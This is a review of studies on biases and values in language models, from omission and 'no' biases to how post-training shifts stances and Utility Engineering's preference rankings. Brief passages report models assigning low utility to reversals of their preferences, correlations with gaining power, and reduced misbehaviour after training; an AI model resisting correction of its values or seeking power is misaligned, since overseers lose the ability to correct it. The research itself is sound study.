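404 Media illustrates the models' lean towards "no" with two questions about someone who is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. The models answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on it instead of helping. These answers contradict each other, because the first means staying on the call and the second means leaving it.

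Asking both questions makes it possible to measure the two biases separately. Let $a_{\text{yes}}$ be the percentage of the time that a model endorses acting when "yes" means act, and $a_{\text{no}}$ the percentage when "no" means act. Then

$$\text{lean to inaction}=50-\frac{a_{\text{yes}}+a_{\text{no}}}{2}$$

$$\text{lean to “no”}=\frac{a_{\text{no}}-a_{\text{yes}}}{2}$$

If a model endorses acting 30% of the time under the first wording and 50% under the second, the average is 40%, which is a 10-point lean to inaction. Half the difference is also 10 points, and that is the lean to "no". The table compares this model with three simpler ones:

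| Model | Acts when "yes" means act | Acts when "no" means act | Lean to inaction | Lean to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 30% | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Always answers "no" | 0% | 100% | 0 | 50 |
| Never acts | 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A study that used only the first wording could not tell the model that always answers "no" from the model that never acts.

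Endorsing action in less than 50% of dilemmas doesn't by itself show that a model is biased towards inaction, because acting may be a bad idea in most of them. Comparing models with people on the same dilemmas helps, because a bad option should lower the endorsement rate for both. But the comparison shows only that models favor inaction more than people do, and people may be biased towards it too.

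The lean towards inaction might reflect a coherent moral view, since many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. The lean towards "no" can't, because it makes the model recommend opposite courses of action in the same situation, depending on how the question is worded.

### Rewording and Reddit

For the second study, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas and recruited 474 more people. The models again showed a stronger omission bias than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards "no", which people did not. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception.

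Models' training data may include many discussions of well-known dilemmas, so the third study adapted everyday ones from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. It put them to 491 people as well as the models. Both biases appeared again in the models. 404 Media reports that the average difference between the "yes" and "no" wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models. If these are full differences, halving them as in the formula gives a lean of about 2 points for people and 5 to 17 for the models.

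### Omission bias across 218 paired scenarios

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with pairs of scenarios that reverse what happens if you do nothing. In one pair, you have badly injured a deer with your car. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for your word, and the question is whether you will have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether you will stop them.

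Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer "yes" and then "no". Someone who wants it left alive should answer "no" and then "yes". Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias. These are some of the results for 13 post-trained models:

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
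| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Tossing a coin would give 25%, 25% and 50%, so a high rate in the first column shows a bias towards inaction only if it exceeds the rate in the second. By that standard, ten of the 13 models leaned towards inaction, while GPT-4o, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned towards action. Lee and colleagues tested three model families at two sizes, and in each family the larger model was less likely to choose inaction both times.

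These rates come from cases chosen to be difficult. Lee and colleagues started with 657 usable pairs and had GPT-4.1 mini answer each from the standpoint of five schools of moral philosophy in turn, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. They kept the 218 pairs on which at least two schools consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models in the main test chose inaction both times in about 30% of the selected pairs, but in only 17% of a random sample from the full set. The study had no human participants, so it can't confirm that models have more omission bias than people.

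A more serious problem is that "no" means inaction in both versions, so a model biased towards saying "no" gets the same result as one biased towards inaction. GPT-4o, the exception to the "no" bias in the earlier version of Cheung and colleagues' paper, also had the lowest rate of inaction here, as we would expect if the test partly measures that bias. To separate the two biases, each version would need a second question in which "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"

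Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts that might reduce the bias. Averaged over eight models, the results were:

| Prompt | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step first | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
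| Answer, imagine the reversed situation, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Thinking step by step removed nearly all of the average lean to inaction. But it made the models only somewhat more consistent, because many of the pairs they had answered "no" twice became "yes" twice. Stating a principle first helped six of the eight models, yet it raised the smaller Llama's rate of inaction from 49.1% to 89.6%. Lee and colleagues suggest that answering early leads a model to justify its first reluctance to act, whereas reasoning first gives it a moral basis for the decision. Since one instruction can halve the lean or nearly double it, the lean doesn't look like a settled value.

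### What pulls an answer towards "no"

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) uses 20 dilemmas, drawn partly from Cheung and colleagues' work, to separate three possible causes of the "no" bias. A model might choose "no" because of the word itself, because it favours the last option (a prompt that ends "Answer yes or no" puts "no" last), or because it tends to reject whatever the question proposes.

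Huang separates these causes by changing one thing at a time. Half the questions ask whether the model approves of a course of action, and half ask whether it opposes it. Putting "no" before "yes" separates a preference for the word from a preference for its position. Replacing the two words with neutral labels such as A and B shows whether the model still leans towards affirming or rejecting the proposal.

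The ten models, tested with various amounts of reasoning, did not all have the same bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall gap, endorsing a course of action 91 percentage points less often when "yes" meant endorsing it than when "no" did. However, Huang had fewer complete sets of answers for this model than planned. The word accounted for 70 points of the gap and its position for 21, and the model showed no clear tendency to reject proposals. This casts doubt on the model's result in the deer-style scenarios, where "no" always meant inaction and the prompts ended with "Answer yes or no."

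GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had an overall gap of only 8 points, indistinguishable from zero. With neutral labels, however, the gap was 42 points in favour of the affirmative answer, whichever course the question proposed. So newer assistants don't all lean towards "no", and a model can be biased even when the gap between two wordings is small.

The size of the gap also depends on the dilemmas. Huang had each model rate the possible courses of action on numerical scales, which gives its stance $\theta$ from −1 to 1, and then modelled its yes-or-no answers like this:

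$$p_{\pm}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta\pm m}{s}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities of endorsing the course when "yes" and "no" respectively mean endorsing it, $m$ is the pull towards answering "yes" (or towards "no", if negative), and $s$ is how gradually the answer changes with the stance $\theta$. With $m=-0.3$ and $s=0.2$, a model that is undecided ($\theta=0$) endorses the course 18% of the time when "yes" means endorsing it and 82% when "no" does. If the model strongly favours the course ($\theta=0.9$), the figures are 95% and nearly 100%. The same bias therefore produces a gap of 64 points on one dilemma and less than 5 on the other. Cheung and colleagues' averages would have been smaller with easier dilemmas, even if the models had been the same.

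The models still made moral judgments despite their inconsistency. Huang let them state a decision in their own words and had other models classify it. The tested models committed to one side in 97.5% of 23,035 replies, and their decisions agreed well with their numerical ratings (a typical correlation of 0.87). A model can have a fairly stable stated preference that a yes-or-no question measures poorly.

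The lean towards "no" also appears outside moral questions, so moral caution is unlikely to explain all of it. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with survey questions, and found that they leaned towards "no" even when "no" meant agreement. In English, replacing neutral A and B options with "yes" and "no" increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

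### Llama 3.1 before and after chat tuning

Cheung and colleagues' fourth study compared the base version of Llama 3.1, the chat version, and Centaur, a version trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Only the chat version showed strong omission and yes-no biases.

The versions share the same pretraining, so differences in pretraining can't explain why only some have the biases. Centaur also had further training but doesn't show the biases, so further training alone isn't enough to produce them.

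The base model's result is harder to interpret. Base models often ignored the content of survey questions, and if this one did the same here and split its answers evenly, it would score zero on both biases, like the coin in the table above. This is less of a concern for Centaur because it was trained to give answers like those of people in experiments.

If the base model was really responding to the dilemmas, one model family is enough to show that chat tuning can produce both biases. It can't show that chat tuning caused them in GPT-4o or Claude, whose base versions are not public. Cheung and colleagues say only that the biases "likely arise" from tuning for chatbot use. Newer models are a reason to keep that caution, since developers tune all of them as assistants, yet some lean towards acting and some towards affirming whatever the question proposes.

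### Two studies of cognitive bias that seem to disagree

An earlier comparison supports Cheung and colleagues. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, in *Instructed to Bias* (2024), tested base and tuned models from the GPT-3, Mistral and T5 families for three biases known from human psychology:

- The decoy effect, where adding a clearly worse third product makes one of the original two more popular.
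- The certainty effect, where people take a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average.
- Belief bias, where people judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable.

The biases were generally stronger in the tuned models. But the researchers had the tuned models write answers, while for base models they compared the probabilities of possible answers, so the two groups differed in how they were tested as well as in training. Some of these biases can also only affect a model that can interpret the question. For example, a conclusion's believability would not sway a model that hasn't learned that diamonds are gems. Some of the increase may therefore come from tuned models responding more to the content of the question.

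Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, then reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They trained two base models, OLMo (7 billion parameters) and T5 (11 billion), on each of two collections of example instructions and answers, Tulu 2 and Flan. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models.

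Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models trained on the same instruction data. The researchers concluded that pretraining mainly shapes the biases, while instruction data and chance modify them. They used a form of fine-tuning that approximates full fine-tuning but needs less computation, and results from fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral supported the same conclusion. OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in pretraining text, so the text alone may not be responsible.

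This does not mean that tuning has little effect. Itzhak and colleagues' own scores for the original models show large changes. On their scale, 1 is the strongest possible bias in the direction expected of people, and negative numbers are in the opposite direction:

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, tuned | T5, base | T5, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
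| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

All the base models are close to zero, unlike most of the tuned models. On valid arguments, tuning moved the two families in opposite directions, which is another reason not to generalize from Llama 3.1 alone.

The two findings are compatible because Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after tuning, while Itzhak and colleagues asked what explains the differences among tuned models. Suppose one base model has no lean towards "no", another has a 10-point lean, and tuning on any ordinary set of instructions adds 20 points. The tuned models end up at 20 and 30. The difference between them comes entirely from pretraining, but a before-and-after comparison would correctly show that tuning added 20 points to each.

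Itzhak and colleagues suspect that tuning brings out tendencies the base model already had. If so, Llama's base model might have a hidden lean towards inaction. Centaur's result is some evidence against this, since different training on the same base model did not bring out the lean. But training on people's choices could also have removed a lean that was already there.

The studies also cover different biases. The 32 biases in the later study include status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, which is close to omission bias. They don't include a bias towards the word "no", which might well depend more on tuning than a bias in reasoning does.

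The two experiments also used different kinds of tuning. Itzhak and colleagues trained only on example answers. Cheung and colleagues compared only the base model with the finished chat model, so their result can't separate the effect of training on people's ratings of answers from that of training on example answers. Testing whether ratings cause the biases would require versions of the same model from before and after training on them. In comments to Dolan, Maier blames the biases on efforts to align the chat model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour, and warns that people's ratings are not enough to detect or avoid such biases.

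## Which stage of post-training sets a model's values

Researchers need copies of a model from before and after each kind of training to find out whether example answers or people's ratings change its judgments. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) made such copies and tracked what they wrote about 11 contested topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They post-trained four base models themselves, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they knew what data each model had seen at each stage.

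### Following a stance through training

The researchers adapted 550 questions, 50 per topic, from a collection written by people in 75 countries. One is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At regular intervals during training, they saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) and had it answer each question five times in its own words. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. If support for immigration goes from 0.30 at one checkpoint to 0.45 at another, the model has drifted by 0.15. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

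Having models write freely avoids their bias toward certain option letters. But "neutral" covers balanced discussions, refusals and presumably also text from a base model that wanders off the subject. Some of the early drift may therefore come from the model learning to answer questions at all.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. The 3-billion-parameter Llama became much more neutral on immigration (+0.38) after SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. Its neutrality came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. After SFT on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, the same base model's neutrality barely changed (+0.01) and its support rose by 0.15.

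These changes match the stances in the data. Of the WildChat conversations related to the 11 topics, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. The developers of both collections wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions. In a sample of 500 neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals of some kind and 38% discussed both sides.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT largely sets a model's values. But GPT-3.5 generated the answers in WildChat and text-davinci-003 generated those in Alpaca, and OpenAI had already post-trained both models. The finding therefore concerns where a new model picks up its stances, which may have originated in the OpenAI models' preference training on people's ratings.

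### Why preference data usually changes little

The researchers then trained the SFT models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two popular collections of answer pairs. They compared three methods: direct preference optimization (DPO), a variant called SimPO that needs no reference copy of the starting model, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

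Preference training mostly left the models' stances where SFT had set them. On abortion, immigration and climate change, 25 of the 27 changes after training on UltraFeedback were 0.20 or smaller. The largest change came from SimPO, which raised support for action on climate change by 0.27.

This is probably because the preferred and rejected answers in these collections usually express similar values and differ more in length, tone or style. If both answers to a question about abortion are neutral and raters prefer the clearer one, the pair trains the model to write clearly but not to change its stance.

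To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues widened the value gap on purpose. They took 9,453 prompts and had another model write two answers to each, one supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the data the supporting answer was always the preferred one, and in the other version it was always the rejected one. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama after SFT on WildChat:

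| Method | Immigration: rise in support when support is preferred | Immigration: rise in opposition when opposition is preferred | Abortion: rise in support when support is preferred | Abortion: rise in opposition when opposition is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

DPO on UltraFeedback had raised support for immigration by only 0.02. So preference optimization can change a model's stances a great deal if the responses in each pair express different values.

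Bhatia and colleagues also conclude that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already favours and moves it only part of the way towards others. That fits the results on immigration but not those on abortion, where DPO moved the model at least as far towards opposition as towards support. They attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and weakening the penalty allowed larger drifts. But the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 20 times as high for DPO as for the other two methods. In another of their runs, PPO increased opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54, compared with 0.31 for DPO. The evidence that the data matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the methods.

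### Mixing two groups' opinions

WildChat and Alpaca differ in many ways besides their stances. Liu and colleagues, whose base models nearly always chose the first option on survey questions, varied only the opinions in the training data. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they took questions on which the groups' majorities disagreed, made 25 rewordings of half of them for training, and held out the other half.

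They built 11 versions of each corpus, in which the share of examples with the first group's majority answer ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They then trained the three base models along five paths. One path used only SFT, and the others followed SFT with DPO, reinforcement learning, or both in either order. For reinforcement learning, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comparing the scores of eight answers to each question. All stages before the last used a 50/50 corpus, so that only the last stage could make a model favor one group's answers.

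The agreement score is the first group's share of the answers that match either group's majority:

$$\mathrm{Agr}(p)=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the corpus that favours the first group, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model's most likely answer matches each group's majority. If a model matches Democrats on 76 questions, Republicans on 19 and neither on 5, its agreement with Democrats is 76/95, or 0.80. The amplification score is how much further the model leans than its corpus:

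$$\mathrm{Amp}(p)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{Agr}(p)-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\mathrm{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

If 60% of the corpus favours Democrats and agreement is 0.80, amplification is 0.20.

The table averages amplification over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%. A model that always sided with the corpus's larger group would average 0.25, and a model with no lean would average −0.25.

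| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.154 | −0.050 |
| SFT, DPO | 0.165 | −0.066 |
| SFT, GRPO | 0.089 | −0.077 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 0.044 | −0.103 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 0.129 | −0.088 |

On the covered questions, SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO amplified the imbalance most. On the other questions, the models still leaned towards the larger group, but usually less than the corpus did. Writing out reasoning before answering kept the models' agreement close to the share in the corpus.

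Some of this amplification comes from scoring only the model's most likely answer. Suppose a model trained on a 60/40 mixture gives the two answers to every question probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. These probabilities match the mixture exactly, but the most likely answer is always the larger group's, so the model's agreement is 1.0 and its amplification is 0.40.

Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with full response distributions and still found amplification, but less of it. That check has a similar weakness, because it scores the model by which group's survey answers it is closer to, and the two groups often differ only slightly. If 55% of one group and 45% of the other say "yes", a model that says "yes" 60% of the time already gets the maximum agreement score of 1.0.

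There is better evidence that DPO makes models overcommit. Confidence was measured on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (all the probability on one option). The models were trained on balanced data, which doesn't justify high confidence. Their confidence was below 0.25 with SFT alone but about 0.7 when DPO followed.

The path that ended in GRPO after DPO had the least amplification and the highest confidence, above 0.9. GRPO trains the model on differences in score among its eight answers, and a confident model tends to give the same answer all eight times. If it gives one answer 99% of the time, all eight will be identical in 92% of cases, and those cases provide no training signal. So this path's low amplification probably means that GRPO had little effect, not that the model copied the mixture faithfully.

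A further test casts doubt on whether these leans are values. Reversing the order of the options usually reversed the lean too, because the models had largely learned which number to choose.

### Undoing a lean

Liu and colleagues next deliberately gave models a political lean and then tried to remove it. They used SFT to train 11 copies of Llama 3.1 on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers. The resulting models' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99.

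A second round of SFT could bring every copy back to an even 0.5 with a corpus that was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on a balanced corpus left the copies close to where they started, and the most one-sided ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach 0.5. On paths that combined DPO and GRPO, some copies did not reach 0.5 with any mixture. With GRPO last, 4 of 11 copies of Llama, 5 of Qwen3 and 8 of OLMo 2 failed to reach it. With DPO last, 3 copies of Llama and 7 of Qwen3 failed, but none of OLMo 2 did.

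The stages were not compared under quite equal conditions. On the longer paths, both earlier stages used the one-sided mixture, so the last stage had to undo two rounds of training. The learning rate for SFT was also 40 times as high as for DPO and GRPO. Developers commonly use a higher rate for SFT, so the result may reflect what happens in practice, but it doesn't show that SFT is inherently better at changing opinions.

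After later training returns a model's answers to balance, the model can still be much easier to push back than another model that gives the same survey answers. The researchers tested how easily 297 Llama checkpoints would switch to the opposing group's answers. In one test, they halved the change that the last training stage had made to the parameters. This switched 32% of answers in models whose later training had changed their original lean, but only 2% in models that had kept it.

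### Leans that pass through unrelated tasks

Developers often train a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher". Liu and colleagues tested whether a teacher's lean would pass to the student if the training data contained no opinion questions. They took pairs of Llama 3.1 teachers with opposite leans and had every teacher answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets: a sentence-completion test, a general knowledge test and school mathematics problems. They then trained copies of three smaller models on each set of answers.

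On average, students of the teacher that favoured the first group agreed with that group more than students of the opposite teacher did, but the effect was small. On the covered questions, the teachers' agreement scores differed by 62.8 percentage points, while the students' differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model. A gap of 1.5 points is only one or two answers in a set of 100 questions, although it is an average over many pairs of students.

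Some of the transfer may come from a habit of choosing one option number, learned from the sentence-completion test. The test's options are numbered 1 and 2, and two teachers with opposite leans could differ by as much as 65 points in how often they chose 1. A student that learned this habit would carry it into a numbered opinion survey. The habit can't explain all of the transfer, because the lean also passed through the knowledge test, which uses letters, and through written solutions to mathematics problems. It is unclear how the lean passed through those.

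### A base model and its assistant version under pressure

Unlike these experiments, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, compared a commercial developer's base model with the assistant made from it. They did so for one model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. They used ten basic values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, power, hedonism and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). The models responded to scenarios that each set two values against each other. In one, an athlete about to break a record sees a rival collapse. GPT-4o rated how much each reply resembled that of a person who holds a given value dear, and whether the reply defended or criticized that value.

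Both the base model and the assistant expressed a value more strongly when prompted to take the viewpoint of someone who supports it, and less strongly when prompted to take the opposing viewpoint. The model could therefore adapt to a role before it became an assistant.

The versions differed more when the prompt invited criticism of a value. On a scale from −2 (strong rejection) to 2 (strong defence), power went from −0.67 in the base model to −1.35 in the assistant, while universalism rose from 0.15 to 0.58. They differed most when the prompt described an emergency and demanded an immediate choice. The table shows how far each value then rose or fell relative to the other nine:

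| Value | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Stimulation | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |

The emergency prompt is written as a commander's urgent update and calls the reader "the sole authority with the power to act". A model trained to continue text may simply continue in a commander's voice, so the base model's response is not good evidence that it seeks power when pressed. Because the scores are relative, a large rise in the score for power also lowers the scores for other values.

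Zhang and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and leave it out of their main findings. They warn that evidence from a single model family is preliminary and can't establish what pretraining or post-training causes in general. The comparison also covers only the models before and after post-training, so it can't show which stage caused the difference.

### From questionnaires to behaviour

The changes so far are all in what models say about values. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on a questionnaire affects anything beyond it. They wrote 594 statements expressing Schwartz's ten values, such as one for achievement about aiming high and working hard. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rated each statement from 1 to 6. For each value, the researchers then used SFT to teach a copy of the model to rate that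 value's statements 1 and keep its usual ratings for the rest. They trained a control copy on its own unchanged ratings.

The copies then judged 2,838 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-4o had labelled each post with the value most at stake and the verdict to expect from someone who cares little about that value. In one example, a person recently out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. Someone who cares little about security would be more likely to blame the person for refusing. The score rises as probability moves towards the expected verdict, and a shift of 10 percentage points from the opposite verdict to the expected one counts as 20 points.

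| Value lowered in training | Falcon3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10.64 | 12.35 | 60.66 |
| Achievement | 13.66 | 19.21 | 39.58 |
| Benevolence | 3.48 | 9.04 | 13.98 |
| Power | −0.87 | 7.43 | 5.35 |
| Conformity | −3.58 | −2.39 | −3.04 |
| Average over seven values | 5.08 | 10.58 | 18.50 |

Training only on numerical ratings therefore changed the models' verdicts on detailed stories, which a habit of choosing low numbers would not easily explain. The size of the effect varied greatly. Training changed the models' ratings of conformity, but this did not carry over to the stories in any model. Nie and colleagues found that statements about taking action transferred more reliably than statements about restraint or deference. DPO with the same statements had almost no effect on two of the models and moved the third slightly in the wrong direction.

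A model that judges a stranger's story is still only stating a judgment. The researchers came closer to measuring behaviour with MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games in which the model chooses what its character does, although its choices affect only what happens in the story. Lowering achievement had the clearest effect, as one might expect in games that reward reaching goals, while lowering power had mixed effects.

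Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models suggest that the effects of some kinds of training spread further than others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas then fell to almost nothing, even though giving advice is quite different from acting in a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Similarly, a model that scores better on a values questionnaire after training on similar questions may have improved only on questions of that kind.

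## Utility Engineering: a consistent ranking of outcomes and what it contains

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for a single ranking of outcomes that would predict a chat model's choices on subjects as different as kayaks, carbon taxes and asteroid impacts. Practice on one kind of questionnaire would be a poor explanation for such a ranking, since it may make a model answer that questionnaire consistently without giving it any preferences outside it. They found that a single ranking fitted the choices of more capable models better, and concluded that value systems have emerged in language models. They also reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Their finding that models choose consistently has held up better than the conclusions they drew from it.

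### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

The researchers, most of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, used 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some are about the reader, such as "You receive a kayak" or "You become the Chief Technology Officer of Google," and others are about the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth.

In each prompt, the researchers presented two outcomes as observations about the world and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model could answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the outcomes so that a habit of choosing one letter would cancel out. The answers had no consequences, so they are stated preferences.

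Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and covering them all would take a lot of computation. The researchers therefore began with a random selection of pairs and fitted a provisional ranking. They then asked mainly about pairs whose outcomes were close together in that ranking and had appeared in few comparisons, refitted the ranking, and repeated the process.

### Turning choices into scores

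A model may choose the kayak over a cloud storage account seven times out of ten. A random utility model describes such choices by giving each option a hidden score plus noise, with the higher total winning. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of outcome $o$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_o$ and variance $\sigma_o^2$. If the noise in the two utilities is independent, the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

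$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below $z$. If the means are one apart and the variances sum to one, the probability of choosing the outcome with the higher mean is $\Phi(1)$, or 0.84. If the variances sum to four, the same difference in means gives $\Phi(0.5)$, or 0.69. Equal means always give 0.5. The researchers adjust the means and variances until these probabilities match the model's choices as closely as possible, then rank the outcomes by their means.

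Other researchers sometimes simplify the formula. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), for example, applies the method to 500 concepts and 12,500 comparisons but fixes every variance at one. A difference of one between the means then always gives a probability of 0.76. Whether the variance can differ between outcomes matters for deciding if a model has one ranking or several.

### How well one ranking fits

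Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 open and five proprietary models, mostly using scores on the knowledge test MMLU to measure capability. The more capable models had clearer preferences: they more often chose the same outcome when its position in the question changed. They also produced fewer cycles, such as preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, which no ranking can fit. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. The fitted scores also predicted held-out choices more accurately for larger models.

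Utility Engineering also tested whether models value gambles as expected utility theory requires. Under that theory, the utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If receiving $100 has a utility of 1 and receiving nothing has a utility of −1, an even chance of either should have a utility of 0. The paper fitted utilities to gambles in the same way as to other outcomes, then measured how far they were from the weighted averages. This error was smaller in more capable models. It was also smaller in more capable models when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election should be the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely the model considers each one. Across models, the error on such questions had a correlation of about −0.68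 with the MMLU score.

The researchers also wrote 20 scenarios in which one starting situation leads to a good ending more often than another, for example 70% of the time instead of 20%. More capable models had utilities for the starting situations that better matched the value of the endings they led to. The match was much worse when the stated odds were unrealistic, such as when working hard made promotion less likely.

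Utility Engineering also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity as it reads the description. In larger models, the probes' utilities predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did, so the information is present inside the model before it compares two outcomes. But a probe would also succeed if the model represented how good most people would find each outcome. Testing whether this information affects the choices requires changing the internal activity and checking whether the choices change.

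The last of these tests let models answer in their own words. One question asked which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility maximization and take it as evidence that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions. However, the models are still only stating preferences, since no painting is at risk. The result shows that two ways of asking about preferences often give the same answer, but differ in a substantial minority of cases. When Zhou and Ackerman fitted rankings by the same method and offered the ranked outcomes as rewards for good work, the rewards did not act as incentives.

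Increasing consistency could come from better comprehension. A small model that misreads descriptions or picks options by their letter will give noisy answers whatever it prefers, while a larger one can easily recognize that an asteroid impact is worse than getting a kayak. A consistent ranking also doesn't have to reflect the model's own preferences, because a model can produce one by predicting someone else's preferences well. Mazeika and colleagues used the same method on Llama 3.3 70B while it played American politicians. The resulting utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13.

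### What the models rank high and low

Most models had similar preferences across 150 US policy proposals, which the researchers connect with earlier findings of a left-leaning bias. Larger models gave lower utilities to outcomes in which an AI gains power by coercion. Utility had a moderate positive correlation with non-coercive power, and this correlation did not change with capability.

The researchers measured how models value delayed money by having them choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. For example, if a payment loses half its value after ten months, it keeps 1/7 of its value after 60 months under a simple hyperbolic curve, but only 1/64 under exponential discounting. More capable models generally fitted the hyperbolic curve better, though the main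 analysis excludes models whose choices gave no consistent curve. People also tend to discount this way, so a model could have learned the pattern from their writing.

A more worrying result is that more capable models tended to give lower utilities to reversals of their stronger preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and having the model rank these futures along with the other outcomes. They say the result does not show that present models actively resist such changes.

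### From utilities to exchange rates

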